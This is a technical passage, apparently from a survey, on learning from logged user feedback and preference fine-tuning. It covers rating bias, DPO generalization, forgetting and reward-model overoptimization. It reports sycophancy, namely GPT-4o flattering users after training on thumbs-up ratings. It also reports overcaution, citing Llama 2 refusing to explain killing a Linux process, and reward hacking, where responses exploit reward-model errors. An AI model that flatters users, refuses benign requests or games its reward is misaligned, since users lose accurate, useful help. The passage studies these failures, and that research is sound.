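OTROPE still treats the response as a single action but applies information about one response to similar ones, much as the regret bounds for structured rewards do. It assumes that the judge makes similar errors on similar responses. That may be reasonable for tone or helpfulness, but two answers that differ only in the name of a president can count as similar even though people rate them very differently.

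## How logged feedback misleads: results from recommender systems

Importance weights correct for the fact that a different model generated the logged responses, but not for which responses users chose to rate. Many users never rate an answer, and those who do may not be typical.

Researchers first met this problem in recommender systems, which choose videos, products or search results for people. Such a system logs what it showed and what users clicked, watched or rated, but not how they would have reacted to anything else. Developers can't easily simulate the missing reactions. Chen, Beutel and colleagues note in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018) that developers have to recommend a video to a real user to find out its reward.

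This is bandit feedback, so the response-level view describes it well. Assigning credit to individual tokens would not help, because it only divides up feedback that comes from an unrepresentative group.

### Who chooses to rate

Selection bias arises when the chance of getting a rating depends on what the rating would be. People mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so a log of film ratings contains too few low ones.

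Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, showed how badly this can distort an evaluation. They filled in the missing ratings in a film dataset so that they knew every rating, then revealed about 5% of them, with high ratings the most likely to appear. They then compared two sets of predictions. Both wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of ratings, but the true rating was one star in the first set and four in the second. The true average errors were 0.102 stars for the first and 0.026 for the second. Averaging over only the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, which reverses the order, because few of the one-star ratings were revealed. Dividing each error by the probability of revealing that rating recovered the true figures.

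The correction also worked on real data. Schnabel and colleagues trained a model on over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had picked for themselves, and tested it on songs picked at random. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989. In a simulated coat shop the reduction was smaller, from 1.202 to 1.093.

The developer of a language model can compute the probability that the model would write a given response, which many recommender logs do not record. But the probability that a user would rate the response is unknown, and an unbiased estimate needs both:

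$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{rated}} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)} \cdot \frac{r_i}{q(x_i,y_i,r_i)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of logged responses, including unrated ones, and $q$ is the probability that a user whose opinion is $r_i$ rates the response.

Suppose users often state something false, and the model either agrees or corrects them. Agreeable answers satisfy 60% of users, and 20% of the satisfied and 2% of the dissatisfied rate them. Corrective answers satisfy 70%, but only 5% of the satisfied rate them, compared with 10% of the dissatisfied. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 answers of each kind, the log contains:

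| | Agreeable | Corrective |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 600 | 700 |
| Thumbs up | 120 | 35 |
| Thumbs down | 8 | 30 |
| Approval among ratings | 94% | 54% |

The corrective answers are better, but the agreeable ones are rated 40 points higher. Weighting by response probability doesn't fix this. If the old model wrote both kinds equally often and a new model always corrects, every corrective answer gets a weight of 2 and every agreeable one a weight of 0. The self-normalized estimate is 54% for this new model and 94% for one that always agrees. The weights change how much each kind of answer counts, but not which users rated it. Counting missing ratings as 0 doesn't help either. With +1 for a thumbs up and −1 for a thumbs down, agreeable answers average 0.112 and corrective ones 0.005.

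Dividing by the true rating probabilities would work. The 120 thumbs up become 120/0.20 = 600 satisfied users, and the 8 thumbs down become 8/0.02 = 400 dissatisfied ones. The difficulty is finding those probabilities. If they depend only on things the developer can observe, such as a user's age, a regression can estimate them. If they depend on satisfaction itself, as here, Schnabel and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

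$$P(\text{rated} \mid r) = \frac{P(r \mid \text{rated})\,P(\text{rated})}{P(r)}$$

The log supplies the numerator, but $P(r)$, the share of all users with opinion $r$, has to come from a small random sample.

They used one set of rating probabilities for all users and items, which would not be enough in this example. Pooling the two kinds of answer gives rating probabilities of about 12% for satisfied users and 5% for dissatisfied ones, and the corrected approval rates are 87% and 35%, still in the wrong order. The developer would need a separate random sample for each kind of answer, which would give the 60% and 70% directly. Millions of voluntary ratings would not be enough, but about 500 ratings in each random sample would, since the gap would then exceed three standard errors.

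Developers can avoid this bias by paying contractors to judge every response they are shown, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The contractors' tastes may still differ from those of users.

### Where a response appears

People click on results near the top of a page partly because they notice them. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) models this position bias by assuming that users click on a result only if they look at it and then find it relevant, and that the chance they look depends only on its rank. If users look at the tenth result 10% of the time, a click there should count ten times as much as a click on a result that everyone sees.

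To estimate these probabilities, they swapped the top result of a search engine for scientific articles with the one at a random rank between 1 and 21. They then compared the displaced result's click rate at its new rank with its click rate at the top to see how much attention each rank gets. The lowest estimate was about 12% of the attention at the top. They trained one ranker with these weights and one without, and mixed the two rankers' results for live users. The weighted ranker won 95 queries, lost 60 and tied 102.

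In simulations, giving the unweighted ranker more clicks hardly improved it, because more data reduces noise but not bias. With little data, though, it did better than the weighted ranker, because large weights add noise. Overestimating small probabilities when computing the weights was harmless or even helpful, but underestimating them could make the results worse.

A chatbot usually shows one answer, so position bias matters mainly when people compare answers side by side. Suppose 20% of people pick the left answer without reading, and 60% of the rest prefer answer B. If answer A is always on the left, it wins 52% of comparisons. If the developer randomizes the order, A wins 42%, and B comes out ahead, as it should. Randomizing is much easier here than on a search page, where moving a poor result to the top makes the results less useful to users. Position bias would also undermine the set-based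 estimator of Bhargava and colleagues, which ignores display order.

### Responses that never appear

Importance weighting requires the old system to give some probability to everything the new one might do, a condition called support. Commercial translation systems violate this condition by always showing the most probable translation. In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) asked whether a system could still learn from their logs.

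The obvious objective is the average, over the log, of each translation's reward times the probability the new system gives it. A system can maximize this objective by copying every logged translation, good or bad, a problem called propensity overfitting. Even with self-normalization, the system can neglect inputs whose logged translations scored poorly. Lawrence and colleagues therefore added a reward model that scores translations missing from the log.

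They tested these objectives on two translation tasks, using BLEU to simulate ratings. Self-normalization alone gained 0.67 BLEU points on TED talks and 0.94 on news. With the reward model and a tuned weight on it, the gains were 2.02 and 1.13. A system trained on reference translations gained about 2.8 on both. Logging random samples instead of the top translation made little difference, with a best gain of 2.09 on TED talks.

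Lawrence and colleagues suggest that varied inputs make up for the lack of varied outputs. The same phrase occurs in many sentences, and the system translates it differently depending on the context, so the log contains alternative translations of phrases even though it has only one translation per sentence. Similarly, in regret theory, structured rewards make exploration easier. However, the systems Lawrence and colleagues studied were linear models with phrase-level features, and the simulated ratings lacked the selection bias of real ones.

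Chatbots normally sample their responses, so support is less of a problem in principle, but a very small probability is almost as bad as zero in practice. If a model corrects users in one conversation out of 10,000, a million conversations contain 100 corrections. At the rating rates in the example, users would rate six or seven of them.

### A live test on YouTube

Chen and colleagues tested corrections for logged data on YouTube, where the recommender chose among millions of videos. They modeled a session as an MDP, with rewards summed over 4 to 10 hours, but weighted each update by the probability ratio for a single recommendation. PPO makes the same approximation when it uses one token's ratio instead of the product over the response. They also had to estimate the old probabilities with an extra output layer, because several recommenders had produced the log and some were deterministic.

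In a simulation with ten items, item $i$ has a reward of $i$, and the old system chooses it with probability $(11-i)/55$, so it chooses the worst items most often. Without the correction, the new system learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward times its old probability. It then picks the best and worst items 4.5% of the time each, and the middle items most often. With the correction, it learns to pick the best item every time.

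The live results were less dramatic:

| Change | Watch time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomized recommendations | +0.07% | – |
| Importance weights | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjusting for a page of several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |
| Raising the cap on weights from about 20 to about 148 | −0.52% | – |

The adjustment in the third row stops training from raising a video's probability once the video is likely to appear somewhere on the page. Each improvement became part of the baseline for the next test, so the effects do not add up to a total, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes.

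The importance weights nearly tripled the share of YouTube's recommendations that came from outside the most popular videos. It is less clear whether users were better off. Chen and colleagues took the increase in videos viewed as a sign of more enjoyment. But in the next test, they counted a rise in watch time as the improvement, although people viewed slightly fewer videos.

The result in the last row is a warning for language models, because the weights of whole responses vary far more than those of single videos. Chen and colleagues suspect that the result comes from propensity overfitting to a few logged actions that happened to earn high rewards. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Makeev and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole sessions.

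### Retraining on the results

A deployed recommender influences the data used to train its next version. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this feedback loop with 100 users whose preferences never change. It measures how much each user's choices overlap with those of the most similar user, compared with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

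Training a recommender once produced a small extra overlap that soon faded. With retraining at every step, the overlap kept growing beyond the ideal level without making the recommendations more useful. This happened with all four realistic methods, from simple popularity rankings to models of individual taste. The users who benefited least tended to be those whose behavior had become most like their neighbor's. The loop also distorts evaluation, because a log produced by one recommender favors others that resemble it. In a preliminary test, weighting the data reduced the overlap and made recommendations more useful.

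The same loop can worsen the problem in the rating example. Suppose the model starts out giving agreeable and corrective answers equally often, and the developer repeatedly fine-tunes it to imitate the answers that received a thumbs up. Agreeable answers get a thumbs up 12% of the time and corrective answers 3.5% of the time, so each round multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by about 3.4.

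| | Agreeable share | Users satisfied | Approval among ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| After three rounds | 98% | 60% | 93% |

The developer's measured approval rises while satisfaction falls. Weighting each approved answer by the inverse of its response probability would stop the compounding and keep the share of agreeable answers at 77%, but the model would still favor the worse kind of answer.

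The effects of RLHF can also compound if each round uses the previous model as its reference. With an unchanged reward model, three rounds at a given $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round at $\beta/3$, so the overall penalty weakens even though $\beta$ stays the same. Keeping the original model as the reference in every round prevents this. Lambert and colleagues warned in 2023 that tuning popular models on user experience could produce complex dynamics, in which desired capabilities come and go with repeated training.

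### Feedback from real users of language systems

The first large test of user ratings for a neural language system was discouraging. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 148,000 star ratings of 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish. Half the titles had five stars. When three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, their ratings did not correlate with the users' (−0.05). Users gave one bean-seed listing a single star, while the experts gave its translation an average of 4.66. Perhaps the users disliked the product, the picture or the purchase. The experts also agreed poorly with one another, so star ratings may just be a bad way to judge product titles.

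A reward model trained on these star ratings predicted them with a correlation of only 0.12, compared with 0.88 for one trained on simulated BLEU ratings. Results from simulated feedback, including those of Lawrence and colleagues, may therefore be too optimistic. Training on the star ratings did not significantly improve translation.

Clicks worked better than star ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 cases in which someone searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, and rewarded translations for using the words of the search query. This improved both BLEU and the match with queries. Someone who searches for a bicycle lock and clicks on a title probably wants a bicycle lock, whereas a star rating is much more ambiguous. The reward also applied to individual words, so the feedback contained token-level information that a star rating lacks.

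The best-known chatbot case is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In an earlier statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused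 too much on short-term feedback".

Some outside accounts are more definite about the cause than OpenAI's own. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on short-term feedback, specifically the thumbs ratings. In its longer account, OpenAI mentions the ratings only as an example of changes that may have contributed.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not stop the update. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, judging by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users. Because OpenAI used thumbs ratings in both training and testing, the test could share the bias it was meant to detect, much as evaluation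 on a recommender's log favors similar recommenders.

The episode may be a real instance of the rating example, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish this because it includes no figures for how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate each kind of answer. Users may just have enjoyed the flattery, in which case a random sample of them would also have approved, and reweighting the ratings would not have helped. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking randomly chosen users what they thought of the answers, both immediately and after they had acted on the advice. OpenAI instead added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over bad behavior even when user metrics look good. These changes should help whichever explanation is right.

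## What carries over to new prompts and responses

Even a perfectly representative set of ratings covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts and responses a model will encounter, so preference fine-tuning is useful only if its effects extend beyond the rated examples. Suppose a person prefers the answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa to the answer "Jacob Zuma". This could affect the model in three ways:

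- **New prompts:** it also gives more current answers about the president of Brazil.
- **New responses to the same prompt:** it becomes less likely to write "It's Jacob Zuma", which nobody rated.
- **Parts of responses:** it makes the token "Jacob" less likely and leaves the harmless tokens alone.

### Why a table predicts none of this

The simplest contextual bandit keeps a table with a separate number for every pair of prompt and response. A label changes only the entries for the responses it compares, so it doesn't change the entries for the question about Brazil or the entry for "It's Jacob Zuma". Each entry is for a whole response, not its individual words. The probabilities of the other responses to the same prompt do shift to keep the total at 1, but they all change by the same factor, whatever their content.

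A token-level table generalizes slightly more than a response-level one. It has a number for each possible next token after each text, so making "Jacob" less likely as the first token makes every response to that prompt that begins with "Jacob" less likely. But it doesn't make "It's Jacob Zuma" less likely, because that response begins with a different token, and it doesn't affect other prompts, because every state includes the prompt. Switching from responses to tokens therefore explains little of the generalization.

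Language models generalize because the same parameters produce all their probabilities. Suppose training makes one small update on response $y$ to prompt $x$, with advantage $A$ and step size $\alpha$. For any other prompt $x'$ and response $y'$, the log-probability changes by about

$$\alpha A\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big\rangle$$

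In a table, this inner product is zero for two different prompts because they share no parameters. In a network, it can be positive or negative, so an update can help or harm responses that nobody rated.

### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO increases the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. This always makes the preferred response more likely in a response-level table, but it may not when responses share parameters.

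For example, suppose a model answers "No" 90% of the time, "Never" 5% and "Yes" 5%, and a training pair prefers "No" to "Never". The model has a single adjustable number, which it multiplies by a score for how affirmative each word is: 2 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". DPO raises the number because "No" is more affirmative than "Never". An increase of 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers the logit of "No" by 1. The last two rows compare this with a table update that improves the odds of "No" over "Never" by the same factor.

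| | No | Never | Yes | Odds of "No" over "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 5% | 5% | 18 |
| After, separate entries | 95% | 2% | 3% | 49 |
| After, shared number | 47% | 1% | 52% | 49 |

Both updates reduce the DPO loss by the same amount, because the loss depends only on those odds.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this effect in real models and called it likelihood displacement. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and forms of "Yes" were among the tokens that gained probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the notable gains went to other forms of the same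 word, such as "yes".

Their analysis traces the problem to pairs of responses that the model represents similarly. DPO pushes the model along the difference between the two representations. If the responses are nearly alike, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point towards something quite different, such as "more affirmative" in the example.

The effect also occurs with longer responses. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented this, and worked better than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the preferred responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO also made both preferred and rejected responses much less likely on test data, so displacement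 carries over to new prompts.

### How much one label teaches

A dataset of $N$ comparisons contains $N$ judgements, however long the responses are. The summarization dataset in one of the experiments below has 92,900 comparisons, each between two summaries of up to 53 tokens. It therefore contains up to 9.8 million tokens of summary text but at most 92,900 bits of judgement, or less than 12 kilobytes.

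The true amount is usually lower. When an InstructGPT labeler ranked nine responses, the 36 comparisons contained at most 18.5 bits, since many of them follow from the others. Labelers also disagreed with each other 27% of the time. If independent random mistakes caused this disagreement, each labeler would be wrong 16% of the time, and a single judgement would provide about 0.36 bits about the correct choice.

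Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. A REINFORCE update is the product of an advantage $A$ and a gradient $S = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Given the current model, $S$ contains no information about the unknown reward function $R$, so all such information has to come through the advantage:

$$I(S A;\, R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A \mid \text{history}) \le \log_2 B$$

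Here $I$ is the information the update provides about $R$, $H$ is the entropy of the advantage, and $B$ is the number of values the advantage can take. If the advantage can take only two values, a response provides at most one bit, regardless of its length.

If so, training very few parameters should be enough. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 answers each would provide at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA (rank 1) for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. It reached the same peak accuracy as training the whole model, both on these problems and on grade-school maths.

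This result is consistent with one bit per answer but doesn't confirm it. Earlier research found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the adapter could hold about 19 bits for every answer. The experiment would probably have come out the same if the model had learned ten bits from each answer. It also used checkable answers, whereas a reward model's score can take many values. With 1,000 possible values, the limit would be about 10 bits per response, though these would be bits about the reward model and not about people. Thinking Machines note that the limit may apply only to policy gradient methods. An algorithm that learned to predict its observations could extract more from each episode.

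Counting the bits in feedback doesn't show how widely the feedback changes a model's behavior. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (blog post, July 2026) describes the success of reinforcement learning as puzzling given how little information each long response provides. Part of the explanation may be that a pretrained model already has many behaviors to choose from. Twenty bits are enough to pick one of a million behaviors, and that choice can then carry over to prompts that nobody rated because all prompts share the same parameters.

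### The same comparisons, with and without fresh responses

Online training, in which a reward model scores fresh responses, uses the same human comparisons as offline DPO, so it isn't obvious why it should work better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by proving that it doesn't under ideal conditions.

In their simplest theorem, an entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty and $\beta = 1$. The proof has three steps:

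1. Every policy defines a score for each response, $r_\pi(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$. Assume that the reward models can represent exactly these scores and no others.
2. The reward model that best fits the comparisons is then $\log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that best fits them directly.
3. The best policy for a reward $r$ is proportional to $\exp(r)$. Since $\exp(\log \hat\pi) = \hat\pi$, reinforcement learning returns the policy that direct training had already found.

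A second theorem covers the usual reference model, provided the policies considered include the best possible ones. Both theorems assume perfect optimization but hold for any dataset, even a small or unrepresentative one.

The experiments contradicted this prediction. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and used the best and worst as a new pair. Offline and online training used the same loss and settings. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred each model's summary to a human-written one.

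| Training | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO after supervised training | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO after offline DPO | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Each figure averages three runs on 600 prompts. Online training from the supervised model beat one pass of offline DPO by about six points at both sizes.

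They then tested possible explanations for the gap between online and offline DPO. Extra training doesn't account for it, since a second offline pass helped less than an online one. Nearly tripling the number of prompts raised the win rates by only 0.5 and 0.4 points, although more fresh samples should have helped if they merely made optimization easier. Online DPO still raised the offline model's win rate from 56.8% to 65.2% when all the training summaries came from the supervised model, so the gap can't be due only to reward models benefiting more from varied data. It may arise partly because offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference model, but earlier work found that adding an explicit KL penalty didn't fully close it.

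### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favor the hypothesis that a function that judges responses well is simpler than one that writes them well, and that networks need less data to learn simpler functions. They compare the problem to a maze, where learning to judge routes requires only some examples of routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while learning to navigate requires knowing which way to turn at every point. A reward model first narrows the search to simple judgements, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that satisfies them.

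This explanation depends on the token-level view, in which a language model's logits act as a Q-function and so have to reflect how the response could continue. The reward model only has to assess the finished text. If a response were a single token, the two tasks would be equally hard, because a softmax would convert rewards directly into the best policy.

The hypothesis therefore predicts that online training helps less with very short responses. On two-word summaries, which *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* calls a "bandit-like" task, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the response-level view, a two-word summary and a full one are each a single action, so that view alone doesn't predict a smaller gain for the shorter one.

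They also tried ROUGE-L, a reward that is hard to judge because it measures overlap with a reference summary that the model cannot see. The online model scored 0.352 and the offline model 0.354. A 1.4B reward model was about as good as a 6.9B one at choosing among a 6.9B model's summaries, which supports the idea that judging summaries is simple.

The results of these tests fit the hypothesis, but other explanations are possible. Sampling 25 two-word summaries at a low temperature may produce many duplicates, leaving little difference between the best and the worst. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has no access to the reference either, so any explanation that relies on an accurate reward model predicts the same failure. Both tests also replaced human preferences with automatic ones.

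### Why DPO's implicit reward generalizes worse

A DPO model can also judge responses, using its scaled log ratio as an implicit reward. This reward is a sum of token scores learned from labels on whole responses, so it tests how well a model can infer the token scores from those labels. On held-out preferences, where guessing would score 0.5, Swamy and colleagues measured 0.526 for the 1.4B DPO model and 0.593 for a separate reward model. A token-by-token model without a reference scored 0.567. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the separate reward model used a learning rate ten times higher. A better score also wouldn't show that the individual token scores were right.

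Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, argue that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from $h$, the network's internal representation of the prompt and complete response. If training adjusts only the final scoring layer, one comparison changes the score of another response in proportion to

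$$\big\langle h_{x',y'},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

The score therefore rises if the new response is closer in meaning to the preferred response than to the rejected one, as far as $h$ captures meaning. The change in an implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses share, so the reward can rise for one response and fall for another that says the same thing in different words.

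An implicit reward can carry over to new prompts and still fail on new responses. In one test, the training pairs preferred agreement with a statement to disagreement. Separate and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrased responses, the separate models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, which means they had learned to prefer paraphrases with the wrong meaning. Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward does no better than chance on unseen one-token responses if the internal representations stay fixed. Under similar conditions, Im and Li had proved that it can generalize to new prompts when the responses stay the same.

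Larger tests with six language models gave more mixed results. UltraFeedback contains general chat preferences, and RewardMATH contains maths comparisons. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
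| RewardMATH | Same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward was better at judging maths and code after training on chat, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open.

They found that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write good ones, so they reject the difficulty of writing them as the reason implicit rewards do worse. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new examples, although the same model could not generate a single correct route. This is possible because the reward depends on the ratio of a response's probability after training to its probability before. Raising that probability from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-29}$ adds $2.3\beta$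 to the response's score, but the model will still practically never write it.

This weakens the claim by Swamy and colleagues that token-by-token reward models do worse because they have to learn something as complex as a policy. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out the explanation Swamy and colleagues give for why online training produces better policies.

### Forgetting depends on who wrote the training data

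Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that models forget less when they learn from their own responses. They fine-tuned a 3B Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, with either supervised learning or GRPO without a KL penalty. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so these results do not come from preference data. At similar accuracy on the new task, GRPO left performance on other benchmarks almost unchanged, while supervised learning reduced it substantially.

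Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. A curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

Suppose a digit classifier is correct if it answers with any even digit. It currently answers "4" 40% of the time, "8" 10% and odd digits 50%. Reinforcement learning from its own answers removes the odd digits and keeps the 4 to 1 ratio, so the model answers "4" 80% of the time and "8" 20%. Supervised learning from labels that are always "8" makes the model answer "8" every time. Both models are perfectly accurate, but the KL divergence of the new model from the old is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards finds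 the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. However, their best predictor of forgetting was the divergence of the old model from the new, so the theorem doesn't fully explain the measurements.

They also tested a rival explanation by Lai and colleagues, that reinforcement learning forgets less because it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. On the science questions, a version of REINFORCE that ignored wrong answers behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, which used wrong answers from another model, behaved like supervised learning. In the image experiment, supervised learning on labels chosen to minimize the divergence from the original model forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to forget less because its training data, the model's own responses, is automatically close to the original model.

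Preference fine-tuning may differ because graded scores rarely tie. Without a KL penalty, there is usually only one best policy, however far it is from the original model, so the theorem's result that training favors the closest of many best policies rarely applies.

### What the reward class leaves out

Bandit theory attributes all generalization to the assumed class of reward functions. But the agreement test showed that two models can represent much the same rewards and fit the same comparisons perfectly, yet rank paraphrases in opposite ways. The network and how it computes the reward affect which of the fitting functions gradient descent finds, so the class alone doesn't determine it.

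The theory also defines success only on the prompts the learner is assumed to face. Two policies with the same reward on those prompts have the same unpenalized regret, even if one has lost the ability to write code because it was trained on another model's answers.

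## How a response can exploit the reward model

Reward models make mistakes, especially on responses unlike those in their training data, and fine-tuning can lead the language model to produce more of the responses that benefit from these mistakes. A response exploits the reward model if it gets a high score without having the quality the score is meant to measure. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, cite Llama 2's chat model, which refused to answer "How do I kill a Linux process?" because it confused stopping a program with killing a living creature. They suggest that reward models overvalue phrases that don't help the user, such as safety warnings, and that training then exploits this.

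The reward model may have learned to overvalue length, or its errors may come from biased user ratings. Whatever their source, a response can exploit these errors even in a pure bandit problem, without a multi-step plan.

### Selecting for error

Suppose a model writes 10,000 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The response with the highest score is the one with the largest error in its favor, and its score is too high by about 3.85 standard deviations on average.

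Real responses differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where the score $S$ is the sum of the quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$. If both are normal with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\, s$$

When quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1, quality accounts for, on average, half of the amount by which a score exceeds the average. The highest-scoring of 10,000 responses then has an average score of 5.45 but an average quality of only 2.72. The score overstates quality, but the highest-scoring response is still the best choice, and choosing from more responses always raises expected quality. Expected quality can fall with more responses only if the errors are of a different kind.

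An exploit can do harm even if it is rare. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, which almost guarantees that it outscores the others, although its quality is −2. The table shows what happens under best-of-n selection, which generates $n$ responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

| $n$ | KL divergence from the reference model | Chance that the trick appears | Average quality of the winner |
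|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 10% | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63% | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | over 99.9% | −2.00 |

The average score of the winner rises in every row, so a developer who saw only the scores would choose the largest $n$.

The KL column comes from the standard formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 3.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $n = 64$. To derive it, let $u$ be the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ responses must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

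$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula is exact if no two responses tie, and is an upper bound otherwise. For example, if the model always writes the same response, selection changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero.

### Measured rises and falls

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a 6B "gold" reward model instead of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2B language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

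The gold reward first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the two methods, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The PPO curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

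Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold rewards, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2B one, yet its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. PPO reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the same divergence can correspond to very different amounts of optimization.

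In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In their theory, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. A policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can then improve on the reference model by at most

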